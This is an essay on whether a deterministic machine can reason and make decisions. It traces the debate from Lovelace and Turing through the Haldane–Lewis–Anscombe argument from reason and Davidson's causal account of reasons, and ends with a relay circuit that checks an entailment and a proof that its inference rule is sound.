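# Whether a deterministic machine can reason and make decisions

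## What does it mean to say that a machine only follows causes?

In ordinary use, a digital computer is deterministic, meaning that its present state, input and program together allow only one next state. Many people conclude from this that a computer cannot reason or make decisions, however closely its output resembles the work of somebody who does. Whether they are right is a question for the philosophy of mind and of action, and partly for logic and decision theory. The question also has some practical importance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) mentions driving, medical diagnosis, banking, law and military targeting as fields in which AI systems already make, or share in, decisions that only people used to make.

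The view is about as old as the design of the computer. *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, which Luigi Menabrea published in 1842 and Ada Lovelace translated with her own notes, describes a mechanical computer that Babbage planned but never finished. Menabrea divides mathematical work into a part that is mechanical, because it obeys "precise and invariable laws" that the operations of matter can express, and a part that needs reasoning. Lovelace made a similar distinction in a note that *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook on her work, reprints. She wrote that the engine can follow an analysis, but "it has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

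Rehak (2025) makes a current version of this argument in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a critique of the stories that companies, politicians and journalists tell about AI. He defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, an outcome that could have been different, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He writes that AI systems "get their 'intentions' set externally and behave deterministically", and he counts the random element in a chatbot's answers as one more design choice. He concludes that AI systems are tools, and that talk of their agency diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them.

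Regulators often describe AI systems as reasoning and making decisions. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of the law on "agentic" AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence), collects examples. A European Commission report attributes "Reasoning" to such systems, and a New South Wales framework describes them as reasoning, deciding and learning. *Mind The Gap* objects that rules written for a system's judgement calls target an "anthropomorphic fiction" and miss the deterministic code, access permissions and software interfaces that govern what the system does. This contrast holds only if deterministic code cannot also reason, and that claim needs an argument.

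### The argument and its terms

With its steps numbered, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer's previous state, with its input and a fixed rule, settles its next state.
2. To reason is to grasp relations such as "this follows from that", and to reach a conclusion on the strength of them.
3. Those relations are not causes.
4. If earlier states and a rule already settle what a system does, no grasp of a non-causal relation plays any part in what it does.
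5. So a computer does not reason.
6. To decide is to settle on an option by reasoning about it.
7. So a computer does not decide.

People who hold the view seldom state step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Steps 1 to 3 could all be true of a machine whose causal workings were its way of grasping what follows from what, and step 4 is needed to rule out that possibility.

Step 1 is the easiest to make exact. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a wheel with three positions that turns by a third of a circle every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in the third position. If s is the position, i is the lever setting and f is the table of moves, then s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)). With the lever off, f takes position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. With the lever on, the wheel stays where it is. If the wheel starts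 at position 1 and the lever stays off, the lamp always lights after two seconds. The same kind of table describes the Manchester computer of 1950, which had about 2^165,000 states.

Any system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws or rules it obeys, allows only one next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Predictability depends on whether somebody can do the calculation, and there may be nobody who can predict what a deterministic machine will do. Turing had a small program on the Manchester machine that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

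Determinism also differs from causation, although the phrase "only follows causes" makes them sound the same. Causation is a relation between events in which one brings about another. If a computer had radium wired into it so that the outcome of some steps depended on radioactive decay, every step would still have a cause, but the computer would not be deterministic.

A computation is a physical process whose states stand for symbols or values and change according to a rule defined over them. The wheel computes only if its positions stand for something. If they stand for 0, 1 and 2, it counts seconds, returning to 0 after 2.

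A logical relation holds between propositions, and has no place or date. The central case is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. English uses "because" for both logical and causal relations, which is one reason people confuse them. A woman at a bus stop says that the bus is late because a lorry has blocked the bridge. The man beside her, who knows nothing about the lorry, says that the bus must be late, because it was due at eight and still has not come at ten past. The lorry caused the delay, while the man's premises are his grounds for concluding that the bus is late. They would entail that conclusion even if nobody were waiting at the stop.

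The two uses can also apply to a single belief. The man may think the bus is late because he has compared the timetable with his watch, or because he is gloomy and thinks so every morning. Either way, something happened in his head, and the whole argument depends on whether it could have been both a cause of his belief and his seeing that the belief follows.

A causal account can explain a machine's wrong answer as well as a right one. In an imaginary dialogue, Turing has someone ask for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. (The mistake is probably deliberate, since Turing later says that a machine trying to pass for a person would introduce mistakes into its arithmetic.) A machine could give this answer even if every part of it worked properly. Turing calls this an error of conclusion, as opposed to an error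 of functioning, and points out that it can arise only when the output signals have some meaning. A full list of the machine's states would explain how it produced 105,621, but that answer is wrong only by the rules of arithmetic.

The word "follows" can mislead here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats determination as a kind of entailment, in which a description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a description of the world at a later time. But this entailment holds between descriptions, and a physicist may be the only one who infers one from the other. A falling stone's later position follows from its earlier position in this sense, though nobody thinks the stone has reasoned.

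Reasoning, then, is arriving at a belief or an intention because of its logical relation to what one already accepts. (Much everyday reasoning relies on something weaker than entailment, such as evidence that makes a conclusion likely, but the argument applies to it in the same way.) List's account of how economists and political scientists explain behaviour provides a usable definition of decision. The agent has several options, considers or evaluates them in light of its goals, and takes one of them on that basis. List allows the evaluation to be anything from slow deliberation to quick instinct, so step 6 is stricter than his scheme if "reasoning" has to mean explicit inference. A fairer reading is that evaluating an option means treating some facts as counting for it and others as counting against it.

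### Three theses in one claim

Much of the argument's pull comes from three different ideas that people tend to hear as one:

- Causes exclude reasons. If physical causes are enough to explain why a system ended up with a conclusion, it did not reach that conclusion for a reason. (The biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the writer C. S. Lewis both argued along these lines about human thought.)
- Rule-following lacks understanding. A system that handles symbols by their form alone has no grasp of what they mean, and so cannot see that one statement follows from another.
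- A fixed outcome excludes choice. If only one next state is possible, the system has no alternatives, and there is nothing for it to choose.

All three appear in Rehak's paper. He says AI systems cannot make truthful claims because "they output exactly what their model architecture and data dictate", which is close to saying that causes exclude reasons. He makes a point about understanding when he writes that language models produce formal sequences of characters whose meaning "technically cannot matter to the system". The remark about deterministic behaviour belongs with his requirement that an agent's action could have turned out differently, which is a point about choice. His complaint that people outside the system set its purposes has no particular connection with determinism, since an engineer could also set the purposes of a machine that acted at random.

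A person can hold any one of the three theses and reject the other two. For example, some people who believe in free will think that a fixed outcome is never a choice. Philosophers call them libertarians, and they hold that free will needs an open future, in which more than one outcome is possible. A libertarian can still grant that a deterministic computer understands arithmetic and adds for good reasons, because adding does not seem to need an open future. Two numbers have only one sum, and a person who could just as easily have arrived at a different one would be a worse reasoner for it.

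The thesis about understanding can also be held without the others. Turing explains the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, a person who calculates by hand from a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". This clerk could do the work with no idea what the figures are for, and in that case any understanding of the work is somewhere else. Yet the clerk has reasons for turning up, such as the pay, and chooses to do so every morning. Someone who models the computer on this clerk can therefore believe that machines understand nothing, while also believing that human thoughts have both causes and reasons and that people choose even if determinism is true.

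A more radical argument does not depend on determinism. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the philosopher James Ross argues that thoughts with a definite logical form cannot be wholly physical. His examples include adding and modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". He allows that such thoughts may have a physical medium, but argues that they have features no physical process can have. If he is right, adding randomness to a machine would not make it capable of such thoughts.

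Adding randomness would not help against the thesis that causes exclude reasons either. A cause that only makes a conclusion likely seems to compete with a reason about as much as a cause that guarantees it. The radium means that the outcome is no longer fixed, but the decay of an atom is not a reason for believing anything. Someone who holds this thesis can accept fixed outcomes, provided that reasons fix them. A chess player sees that she has mate in one move, and she plays it. She was never likely to do anything else, but she still chose. A defender of the thesis cannot accept that the chemistry of the player's brain was enough to produce the move. The defender can also accept that reasoning may follow rules, since a pupil who uses the method for long division because he sees why it works is following a rule and understands it.

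An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps separate the worry about reasons from the worry about choice. Ted gets up during a football game to fetch a beer. The events just before (the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one) look like good reasons for getting up. Under determinism, the state of the world in 1900 also entails that he gets up, and that state looks far beyond his control. People who worry that a fixed outcome leaves no choice are usually thinking of distant causes like this one. For those who think that causes exclude reasons, the problem concerns the events just before he got up, and whether his thirst moved him as a reason or only as a cause.

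So answering one question leaves the others open. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers were compatibilists, who think that free choice can exist in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can consistently also hold that no computer understands any of the words it prints.

### The same argument applied to brains

The seven steps don't depend on what the machine is made of. If we replace "computer" with "brain" and suppose that brains obey deterministic laws, the conclusion is that people do not reason or decide. That supposition may be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on whether determinism is true. But the argument would rule out human reasoning if determinism were true, which is more than most people who use it against computers intend. List makes a parallel point about mechanism, quoting the philosopher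 Daniel Dennett's description of a person as an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If being built from mindless parts ruled out free will in an AI system, it would also rule it out in people.

Alan Turing discussed this difficulty in a 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer "is completely determined". He thought that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that imitates a person, however well, is "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

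Anyone who applies the argument to computers but not to human beings has to name a difference between brains and computers that affects one of its steps. One candidate is indeterminism. According to *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the physicist Arthur Eddington argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory to predict what a brain will do. If he is right, step 1 fails for brains, and their outcomes are not fixed. But indeterminism does not by itself explain how a brain gets from causes to reasons, because a chance event in a nerve cell is no more an entailment than a determined one is.

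Another possible difference is continuity. Turing concedes that the nervous system does not click from one definite state to the next as the wheel does, and that a small error about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. This difference is real, but it concerns how precisely one would have to measure. A continuous system can still be deterministic. The planets of Newtonian physics move continuously, and that physics was the model for the classic statements of determinism.

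A defender might say instead that people, unlike machines, do not live by a complete set of rules. Turing agrees that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when red and green traffic lights come on together, but he thinks the argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Showing that people have no complete set of rules of conduct does not show that no complete set of laws governs their behaviour, and Turing knows of no circumstances in which anyone could say they had searched enough to rule out such laws.

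A defender can also point to the remaining differences: that people are conscious, that their purposes are their own, or, with Ross, that part of human thought is not physical. Any of these might be the difference that matters. But then the case against the machine rests on that difference, and the fact that each state of the computer determines the next adds little. Someone who relies on consciousness, for example, would presumably say the same about an unconscious machine that contained radium and so was not deterministic.

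The alternative is to accept the result for people as well. Some philosophers accept it for choice. List describes free-will sceptics as thinking that a supposedly free choice is no more under our control than a reflex. Accepting it for reasoning is harder, because the person who has just argued from step 1 to step 5 presumably used a brain to do so, and believes he has reasoned.

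## If a conclusion is caused, can it also be reached for a reason?

Several writers have argued that the denial of human reasoning refutes itself. If physical causes settle what people think, they say, then nobody believes anything for a reason, including the people who believe that physical causes settle what we think. Philosophers call this the argument from reason. These writers were arguing against theories about human beings, and few had computers in mind. But their argument depends on the same idea as step 4 of the case against the machine, which is that once earlier states have settled a result, understanding what follows from what can't affect it.

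### From Epicurus to Lewis

Popper's *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* traces the argument back at least to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Epicurus wrote that someone who says everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because the denial also happens by necessity. Popper thinks this may have been Epicurus's main reason for holding that atoms sometimes swerve from their paths. As it stands, the argument is weak. A determinist can hold that the denial was inevitable but is still false, and pointing out the error may help cause the other person to change their mind.

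Haldane based the argument on chemistry instead of necessity. The philosopher Victor Reppert, one of the argument's main defenders today, quotes the 1927 version in *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023). Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his thinking, he has no reason to trust his beliefs. They might be "sound chemically", but that would not make their logic sound. He would then have no reason to believe that his brain consists of atoms, so the theory would undermine the grounds for believing it. In 1932 he wrote more briefly that opinions resulting from brain chemistry "are determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic".

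In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalls meeting this difficulty in his laboratory work, where he treated himself as a chemical system. A dog that drinks dilute hydrochloric acid excretes part of it as ammonium chloride. He reasoned that men work in a similar way, so eating ammonium chloride would make him more acid. He ate some, and it did. Yet he could not see what guaranteed that his thoughts were logical if they also depended on chemical processes, so the success of his chemistry seemed to weaken his grounds for trusting the reasoning behind it.

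C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947), which argues against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is and that every event has natural causes. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) compares the chapter with its later revision and identifies the rule behind the first version. Lewis wrote that no thought is "valid if it can be fully explained as the result of ...". He took naturalism to imply that such causes explain every thought. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, and the case for naturalism becomes "a proof that there are no such things as proofs".

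The rule has some appeal because people apply something like it every day. Suppose two neighbours avoid the same dog. One saw it attack somebody last month. The other has feared all dogs since a bad experience with one as a child. Once we learn this, we stop treating the second neighbour's opinion as evidence about the dog. Lewis in effect extended this treatment to every belief that has a complete natural explanation.

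### Anscombe's reply

Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, replied to Lewis at the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. She argued that Lewis had not refuted naturalism, though she had no wish to defend it and saw no sufficiently good reason to hold it.

She began with the word "irrational", which people normally apply to causes such as passion, self-interest and stubborn loyalty to a party. We distrust beliefs with these causes because we know from experience that such causes often produce bad beliefs. A childhood fright discredits the neighbour's opinion because frights of that sort also make people afraid of harmless dogs. The firing of a nerve cell is only non-rational, meaning that it is not itself a piece of reasoning. We have no similar evidence that nerve cells in general produce bad beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could gather it, since they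 are active in the best thinking as well as the worst. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), part of a series that defends Lewis, concedes the point. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, adds that knowledge often has non-rational causes. For example, a tree in his garden sometimes causes him to believe that it is there, and his belief is no worse because the tree is not rational.

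Anscombe also asked what Lewis could mean by "valid". We distinguish valid reasoning from invalid reasoning by examining the argument, for instance by looking for a case in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. A discovery about the arguer's brain would not change the result, so it could not show that all reasoning is invalid.

Anscombe's remaining criticism concerned the words "why", "because" and "explanation". Asking why someone believes something can mean asking how the belief came about, which is a different question from whether it is justified. Suppose a pupil writes out a proof that there is no largest prime number. His teacher checks it line by line and finds that each step follows. A neurologist with a complete record of the pupil's brain might explain why his hand wrote those lines, and might even have predicted them. That explanation could be complete without showing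 whether the proof works. Anscombe was willing to suppose that naturalists might one day have a science that could predict anyone's conclusions. She held that if a man's reasons were good, and were "genuinely his reasons", his thought would still be rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

This is enough to defeat the rule of 1947, since a complete causal explanation of a belief does not by itself discredit it. It is less clear that causes are irrelevant, because that depends on what "genuinely" means. Suppose a second pupil has copied the same proof from the boy next to him. He can recite it, and every line is correct, but he believes the conclusion because he trusts his neighbour. The two pupils differ in how they came to their belief. Reppert makes this objection in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007), arguing that to call reasons someone's own is already to make a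 claim about what produces and sustains the belief. He seems to be right, because whether a particular person inferred a conclusion depends on that person's history, even though whether the conclusion follows does not.

### Lewis's second version

Lewis accepted the criticisms of "irrational" and "valid" in a note that the club printed with Anscombe's paper. He later rewrote the chapter for a paperback published in 1960, replacing ten paragraphs with twenty-five by Smilde's count. He removed the word "irrational" and began the new part by distinguishing the causal and logical senses of "because". He called the causal relation Cause and Effect, and his example was that Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday. He called the logical relation Ground and Consequent, and his example was that Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet, and he always gets up early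 when he is well.

With its steps numbered, the new argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In good reasoning the premises are a ground for the conclusion.
2. Coming to believe the conclusion is also an event, and if naturalism is true, every event belongs to a chain of causes and effects.
3. A ground does not produce a belief simply by being a ground. People often miss what follows from their own beliefs, and they believe many things for which they have no grounds.
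4. So when someone really infers a conclusion, she sees that the premises support it, and her seeing this brings about the belief.
5. If causes that contain no insight are enough to explain a belief, then seeing the ground did not bring it about.
6. If naturalism is true, causes of that kind are enough to explain every belief.
7. So if naturalism is true, nobody ever infers anything.

This argument is much better than the 1947 one. It does not depend on calling nerve cells irrational, and steps 3 and 4 explain what is wrong with the pupil who copied. They also provide a test for machines. A machine that holds the premises and prints the conclusion would pass only if it printed the conclusion because of something that amounts to registering the connection between them.

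Step 5 is the doubtful one. Lewis supported it with a comparison that *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) quotes. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in someone's ears, the ringing is not hearing. Likewise, he thought, a belief is not knowledge if we can fully explain it without mentioning what it is about. He concluded that the truth we know must itself determine our act of knowing it.

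But hearing a real bell also has a complete physical explanation, which runs from the bell through the air to the ear and the brain. The ringing that comes with a cold does not count as hearing because no bell is among its causes. So the comparison supports the claim that knowledge depends on which causes a belief has, but not the claim that a complete set of physical causes rules out knowledge. It still leaves naturalists with a problem, because an entailment, unlike a bell, has no place or date and cannot push anything. An entailment can matter to what someone believes only through something in her that can have effects.

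Lewis considered three natural sources of insight (natural selection, experience and daily practice) and rejected them all. He argued that selection could make our responses more useful without turning them into insight. An eye responds to light far better than a light-sensitive patch of skin does, but that improvement alone does not amount to knowing anything about light.

In 1963, the philosopher Richard Taylor made a related argument about stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. A train passenger who thinks the stones rolled into that pattern by accident cannot also treat them as evidence that he is entering Wales. Taylor thought it equally irrational to trust our senses while believing that purposeless forces produced them. Oppy replies that the two cases differ. The stones would stop being evidence if nothing connected their message with the position of the border, but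 evolution does connect our senses with our surroundings, although nobody arranged it. This is a good answer about eyesight but a less complete answer to Lewis, who could grant that evolution made our beliefs reliable and still ask whether we ever hold one because we have seen that it follows.

Critics of step 5 often say that Lewis counted one thing as two. Pints with Jack (2023) reports the reply of the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, who appeals to the theory that mental events are brain events. On this theory, seeing that the premises support the conclusion is itself a brain event, so a physiologist's complete list of the belief's causes would include it under a physiological name. Oppy, who holds the same sort of theory, objects that Haldane's picture of what makes up a thought is too simple. In his view, a thought is a state of a network of neurons with a certain history, including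 learning and evolution, and with certain causal relations to its surroundings. The motions of atoms in the skull are only part of this. Pints with Jack answers that these are not self-evidently legitimate exceptions to Lewis's principle. That is fair, but the principle is not self-evident either, and Lewis needs it to show that naturalists contradict themselves.

Reppert prefers to treat the argument as a demand for an explanation. Everyone in the debate agrees that people sometimes reason, but he thinks naturalism explains this badly. In his view, naturalists still need to explain mental causation, meaning how what we think can affect what happens. In a comment on his 2023 post, Reppert adds that logical truths hold in every possible world, including worlds with different laws of physics, so logic cannot come from physics. This is a good reason not to treat entailment as a physical relation,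 but it doesn't settle whether the steps of a physical process can match entailments.

Anscombe thought the 1960 chapter was a real improvement. But when she reprinted her reply in 1981, she wrote that Lewis had still not explored his crucial idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known. She also did not think anyone had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected to the belief actually occurring.

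### Haldane's retraction

By the time Lewis made him famous for the argument, Haldane had become a materialist. His 1940 essay credits Friedrich Engels and Lenin with solving his difficulties but, as Reppert observes, does not rebut what he had written in 1927. He came closer to a rebuttal in a 1948 attack on Lewis, reprinted in *A Scientist Strikes Back*. He believed in thought only as a process that fairly often leads to truth. He pointed out that for over two thousand years educated people believed Euclid had proved several propositions that he had not. He also said that a narcotic in Lewis's coffee would stop Lewis thinking, whether about the college wine cellar or the attributes of God. This shows that thought depends on chemistry, which Lewis had no need to deny, but it does not explain how a chemical process could be a piece of reasoning. Haldane admitted that he could not give a better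 account of thought than Lewis could.

He withdrew the old argument in 1954, in an article for the *Literary Guide* called "I Repent an Error". Reppert gives Benjamin Fain's summary of the article. Computers follow the laws of physics, and they also fully follow the laws of logic. We can compare the brain to a computer, so the mind can be both physical and logical.

Haldane made two claims in his 1932 version of the argument. The first is that if materialism is true, we cannot know that it is true. The second is that opinions that come from brain chemistry obey the laws of chemistry and not those of logic. Popper, who also used the computer as a counterexample, held that it refutes the second claim but not the first.

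Even the second sentence contains two claims. A result may obey the laws of logic in the sense that it agrees with them, as a correct sum agrees with the rules of arithmetic. Or it may obey them in the stronger sense that it came about because of the logical relation. Haldane's sentence implies that physical causes exclude even agreement, and any working adding machine shows that this is false. (Fain's "full accordance" is too generous, since a machine in perfect working order could also have given Turing's wrong sum.)

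The adding machine does not settle the stronger claim, in Lewis's step 4. People who disagree about whether computers reason are disputing this same claim. Someone who denies that computers reason can agree that they give correct answers but say they do so without grasping why the answers are correct. Popper later revised Haldane's argument along these lines, starting from the fact that human minds design computers to follow logic. So the retraction removes the claim that a system cannot both follow causes and reach correct answers, but showing that the system reaches them by reasoning takes a further argument.

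### Causing a belief in the right way

Donald Davidson supplied much of that argument, though his subject was action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he observed that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her aunt, whom she is fond of and whose house she would like to inherit. Either would be reason enough to go, but she may have gone only out of fondness. On Davidson's account, this is true if her fondness, together with her belief that a visit would please her aunt, caused her to go, and her interest in the house did not. He held that reasons explain actions by being among their causes. Many philosophers of the time who were influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, including Anscombe, denied this.

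The same answer works for belief. The man at the bus stop has worked out that the bus is late if comparing the timetable with his watch caused him to believe it, but not if his gloom did, even though he could defend the belief well if someone asked. So a belief can be caused and still be reasoned. A belief that nothing in his thinking had caused would not be a result of his reasoning.

Davidson also answered the objection that if physical causes produce a conclusion, reasons play no part in producing it. One event can have several descriptions. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper caused a disaster reported on page 13 of another. Then the event on page 5 caused the event on page 13, although no law of nature links events by the pages they are reported on. The laws apply to the same events described in other terms, such as wind speed and the strength of roofs. In the same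 way, a thought may cause a conclusion even though the only strict laws that cover the two events are physical.

The example can also support the other side, because the hurricane did not flatten anything by being reported on page 5. A critic can say that thoughts, too, have their effects through their chemistry, and that what they are about makes no more difference than the page number. This is Reppert's problem of mental causation again, and identifying thoughts with brain events does not solve it. Answering the critic requires showing how a mechanism could be built so that when its states stand for different things, they also have different effects.

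Davidson's account removes the charge that determinists refute themselves, which Patricia Churchland rejected in "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (1981). The charge depends on the premise that nobody holds a caused belief for reasons, and a determinist need not accept that premise. If reasons are causes, she can say that evidence caused her to believe in determinism, and that this is what believing it for a reason consists in. She may be wrong about both determinism and reasons, but she does not contradict herself.

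A reason can cause what someone does without their doing it for that reason, as Davidson himself pointed out in "Freedom to Act" (1973). In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the man falls. The climber's want and belief were a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not let go for that reason or do anything intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. For someone to act for a reason, the reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

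Beliefs have deviant chains too. Suppose the man at the stop sees that it is ten past eight and remembers that the bus was due at eight. This makes him anxious about his job, and when he is anxious he believes every unwelcome thought that occurs to him, including the thought that the bus is late. His premises support this belief and caused it. He would not have had it without them, since a later time on the timetable would have left him calm. Even so, he has not inferred that the bus is late. In the same state of mind he would have been just as ready to believe that he had left the gas on, which nothing in the timetable supports.

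The trouble is that his anxiety retains nothing of what the premises were about. This suggests that the right way requires, in part, a process that depends on the content of the premises, so that across a range of premises it tends to reach conclusions they support and not ones they don't. This is not a full definition, and philosophers have kept finding counterexamples to definitions of this kind. But it goes further than Lewis or Anscombe did in explaining how grounds connect with the occurrence of a belief, and a system can meet this requirement whether or not it is deterministic.

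The same distinction applies to machines. Suppose two computers at a bus depot each store the time a bus was due and the present time. One subtracts the due time from the present time, gets ten minutes, and prints "late". In the other, storing those particular digits happens to overheat a faulty chip, and the fault makes it print "late". Both outputs are correct, and the stored times caused both. The machines are equally deterministic, but only the first has done anything that could count as working out that the bus is late.

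## How can a chain of causes work out a logical relation?

The depot computer reliably subtracts one time from another because its builders made its physical changes match the rules of subtraction. Engineers can do the same for logic by building a mechanism whose ordinary physical changes match which statements follow from which. They need a way to read physical states as symbols, parts that change state only as certain rules of inference allow, and a proof that those rules never lead from true statements to a false one.

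### From switches to gates

The usual starting point is Claude Shannon's master's thesis at MIT, *A symbolic analysis of relay and switching circuits* (Shannon, 1940), which he wrote in 1937 but which MIT's record dates to 1940. It studied relays, switches that an electric current opens or closes, which were the building blocks of automatic telephone exchanges. According to Inventaire's catalogue entry on the thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon proved that engineers could use Boolean algebra, a way of calculating with the two values true and false, to simplify arrangements of relays. He also proved that arrangements of relays could solve problems in Boolean algebra. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, points out that other people were working on similar theories, and that the algebra at first helped in only a few situations.

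A logic gate is a small circuit that computes one logical operation. Suppose a wire runs from a battery to a lamp through two switches, one after the other. The lamp lights only if both switches are closed. If a closed switch stands for a true statement and a lit lamp for a true result, the circuit computes "and". If each switch has its own branch of the wire, one closed switch is enough to light the lamp, and the circuit computes "or". A relay that breaks the lamp's circuit when current reaches the relay computes "not".

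The current follows the laws of electricity in all three circuits, and those laws don't involve truth. What the switches and lamps stand for is also a matter of convention. If an open switch and a dark lamp both stand for "true", the circuit that computed "and" now computes "or". This is one reason to ask whether such symbols mean anything to the machine itself.

### A solver at work

A few relays are enough to test whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Take the bus again, with A for "a lorry is blocking the bridge", B for "the driver is ill" and C for "the bus is late". The premises are:

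1. A or B.
2. Not-A or C.
3. Not-B or C.

The second premise is equivalent to "if a lorry is blocking the bridge, the bus is late", since it is false only when A is true and C is false. The third is the same kind of conditional about the driver. Does C follow from the premises?

The machine has six relays, labelled A, not-A, B, not-B, C and not-C. Each relay stands for a statement. It turns on when the machine assumes or derives that statement, and then stays on. The machine's only rule of inference is that "X or Y" and the denial of X together give Y. The builder turns each premise into two connections that apply this rule. For premise 1, they run from not-A to B and from not-B to A. For premise 2, they run from A to C and from not-C to not-A. For premise 3, they run from B to C and from not-C to not-B. A lamp comes on if the relays for a statement and its denial are both on.

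A clock allows one relay to switch at each tick. To test C, somebody turns on its denial, and the run goes like this:

- At the start, not-C is on.
- At tick 1, the connection for premise 2 turns on not-A.
- At tick 2, the connection for premise 3 turns on not-B.
- At tick 3, the connection for premise 1 runs from not-A and turns on B. Now B and not-B are both on, and the lamp lights.

If neither A nor B is true, "A or B" is false, and the lamp signals that contradiction. So the three premises cannot all be true while C is false, which means they entail C.

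With three letters there are only eight possible cases, so anyone can check the result by hand.

| A | B | C | A or B | Not-A or C | Not-B or C | All premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | false | no |
| true | false | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | false | true | no |
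| false | true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | true | true | false | no |
| false | false | true | false | true | true | no |
| false | false | false | false | true | true | no |

All the premises are true in three of the cases, and C is true in all three. The machine's run covers the four cases in which C is false. Deriving not-A rules out the two in which A is true. Deriving not-B rules out the case in which only B is true, and premise 1 rules out the remaining case.

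The machine also has to give a different answer when the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the builder removes the connections for premise 3, so that nothing links the driver's illness to a late bus. Turning on not-C now turns on not-A, which turns on B, but the chain stops there and the lamp stays dark. The relays that are on describe a case in which the driver is ill, the bridge is clear and the bus is on time. In that case, both remaining premises are true and C is false. The machine's behavior therefore depends on what the premises support, unlike that of the anxious man at the bus stop.

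### Why the rules can be trusted

The table checks one problem. To trust the machine with others, its builder needs a proof of soundness. A set of rules is sound if everything that anyone can derive with it from some premises is also entailed by them. Logicians write ⊢ for "derives" and ⊨ for "entails", so for any premises Γ and any conclusion φ:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.

The machine's rule, which derives Y from "X or Y" and the denial of X, never leads from truths to a falsehood. In any case where "X or Y" and the denial of X are both true, X is false and at least one of X and Y is true, so Y is true. It follows that in any case where the premises and the starting assumption are true, every statement in the series is true, however long the series is, because each step applies the rule to statements that are already true in that case. If the series reaches both B and not-B, both would have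 to be true in that case, which is impossible. So there is no case where the premises and the assumption are all true, which means that the premises entail the denial of the assumption.

This argument covers every run of every machine that follows the rule. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas describes a general connection between machines and proofs. He suggests writing down formulae for the situation before and after each operation of a machine, and noting which rule the operation corresponds to. With enough time, paper and patience, this produces a formal proof. Lucas was arguing that minds are not machines, so he was not inclined to exaggerate what machines do.

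A soundness proof covers a machine's rules but doesn't guarantee that the machine will follow them, since a relay can still stick. Suppes (2007) emphasises in *Causality and Computation* that whether a particular machine follows its rules is an empirical matter. Physical causes sometimes interfere with a computation, and his plainest example is a power failure. He concludes only that correctness "most of the time" is the best anyone can hope for in a real machine. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who treated error as an essential part of the process and calculated how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components.

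### Steps in time and a relation outside it

The relays switch in a definite order. Not-A comes on before B and helps turn it on. The entailment has no order in time. The premises did not begin to entail C at tick 3, and the table lists the same eight cases whichever row the reader starts with.

Very different series of causes can reach the same result. The clock could switch on not-B before not-A. A faster machine could switch both on at once and light the lamp a tick earlier. A person could instead argue forwards that if A is true then C is, if B is true then C is, and one of them is true, so C is true either way. Eight small circuits could check the rows of the table at the same time. Any of these could run on relays, transistors or marbles. Suppes calls this a one-to-many relation between the norm of correctness and actual computations. The norm requires a correct answer but usually does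 not fix the individual steps.

The steps do not even have to be deterministic, because a machine that randomises within the rules is as sound as one with a fixed order. For example, the decay of radium could determine which relay switches next. Lucas considers such a device and notes that it may select only among permitted operations. He writes that it is all right to add a random number to both sides of an equation, but not to add different numbers to the two sides.

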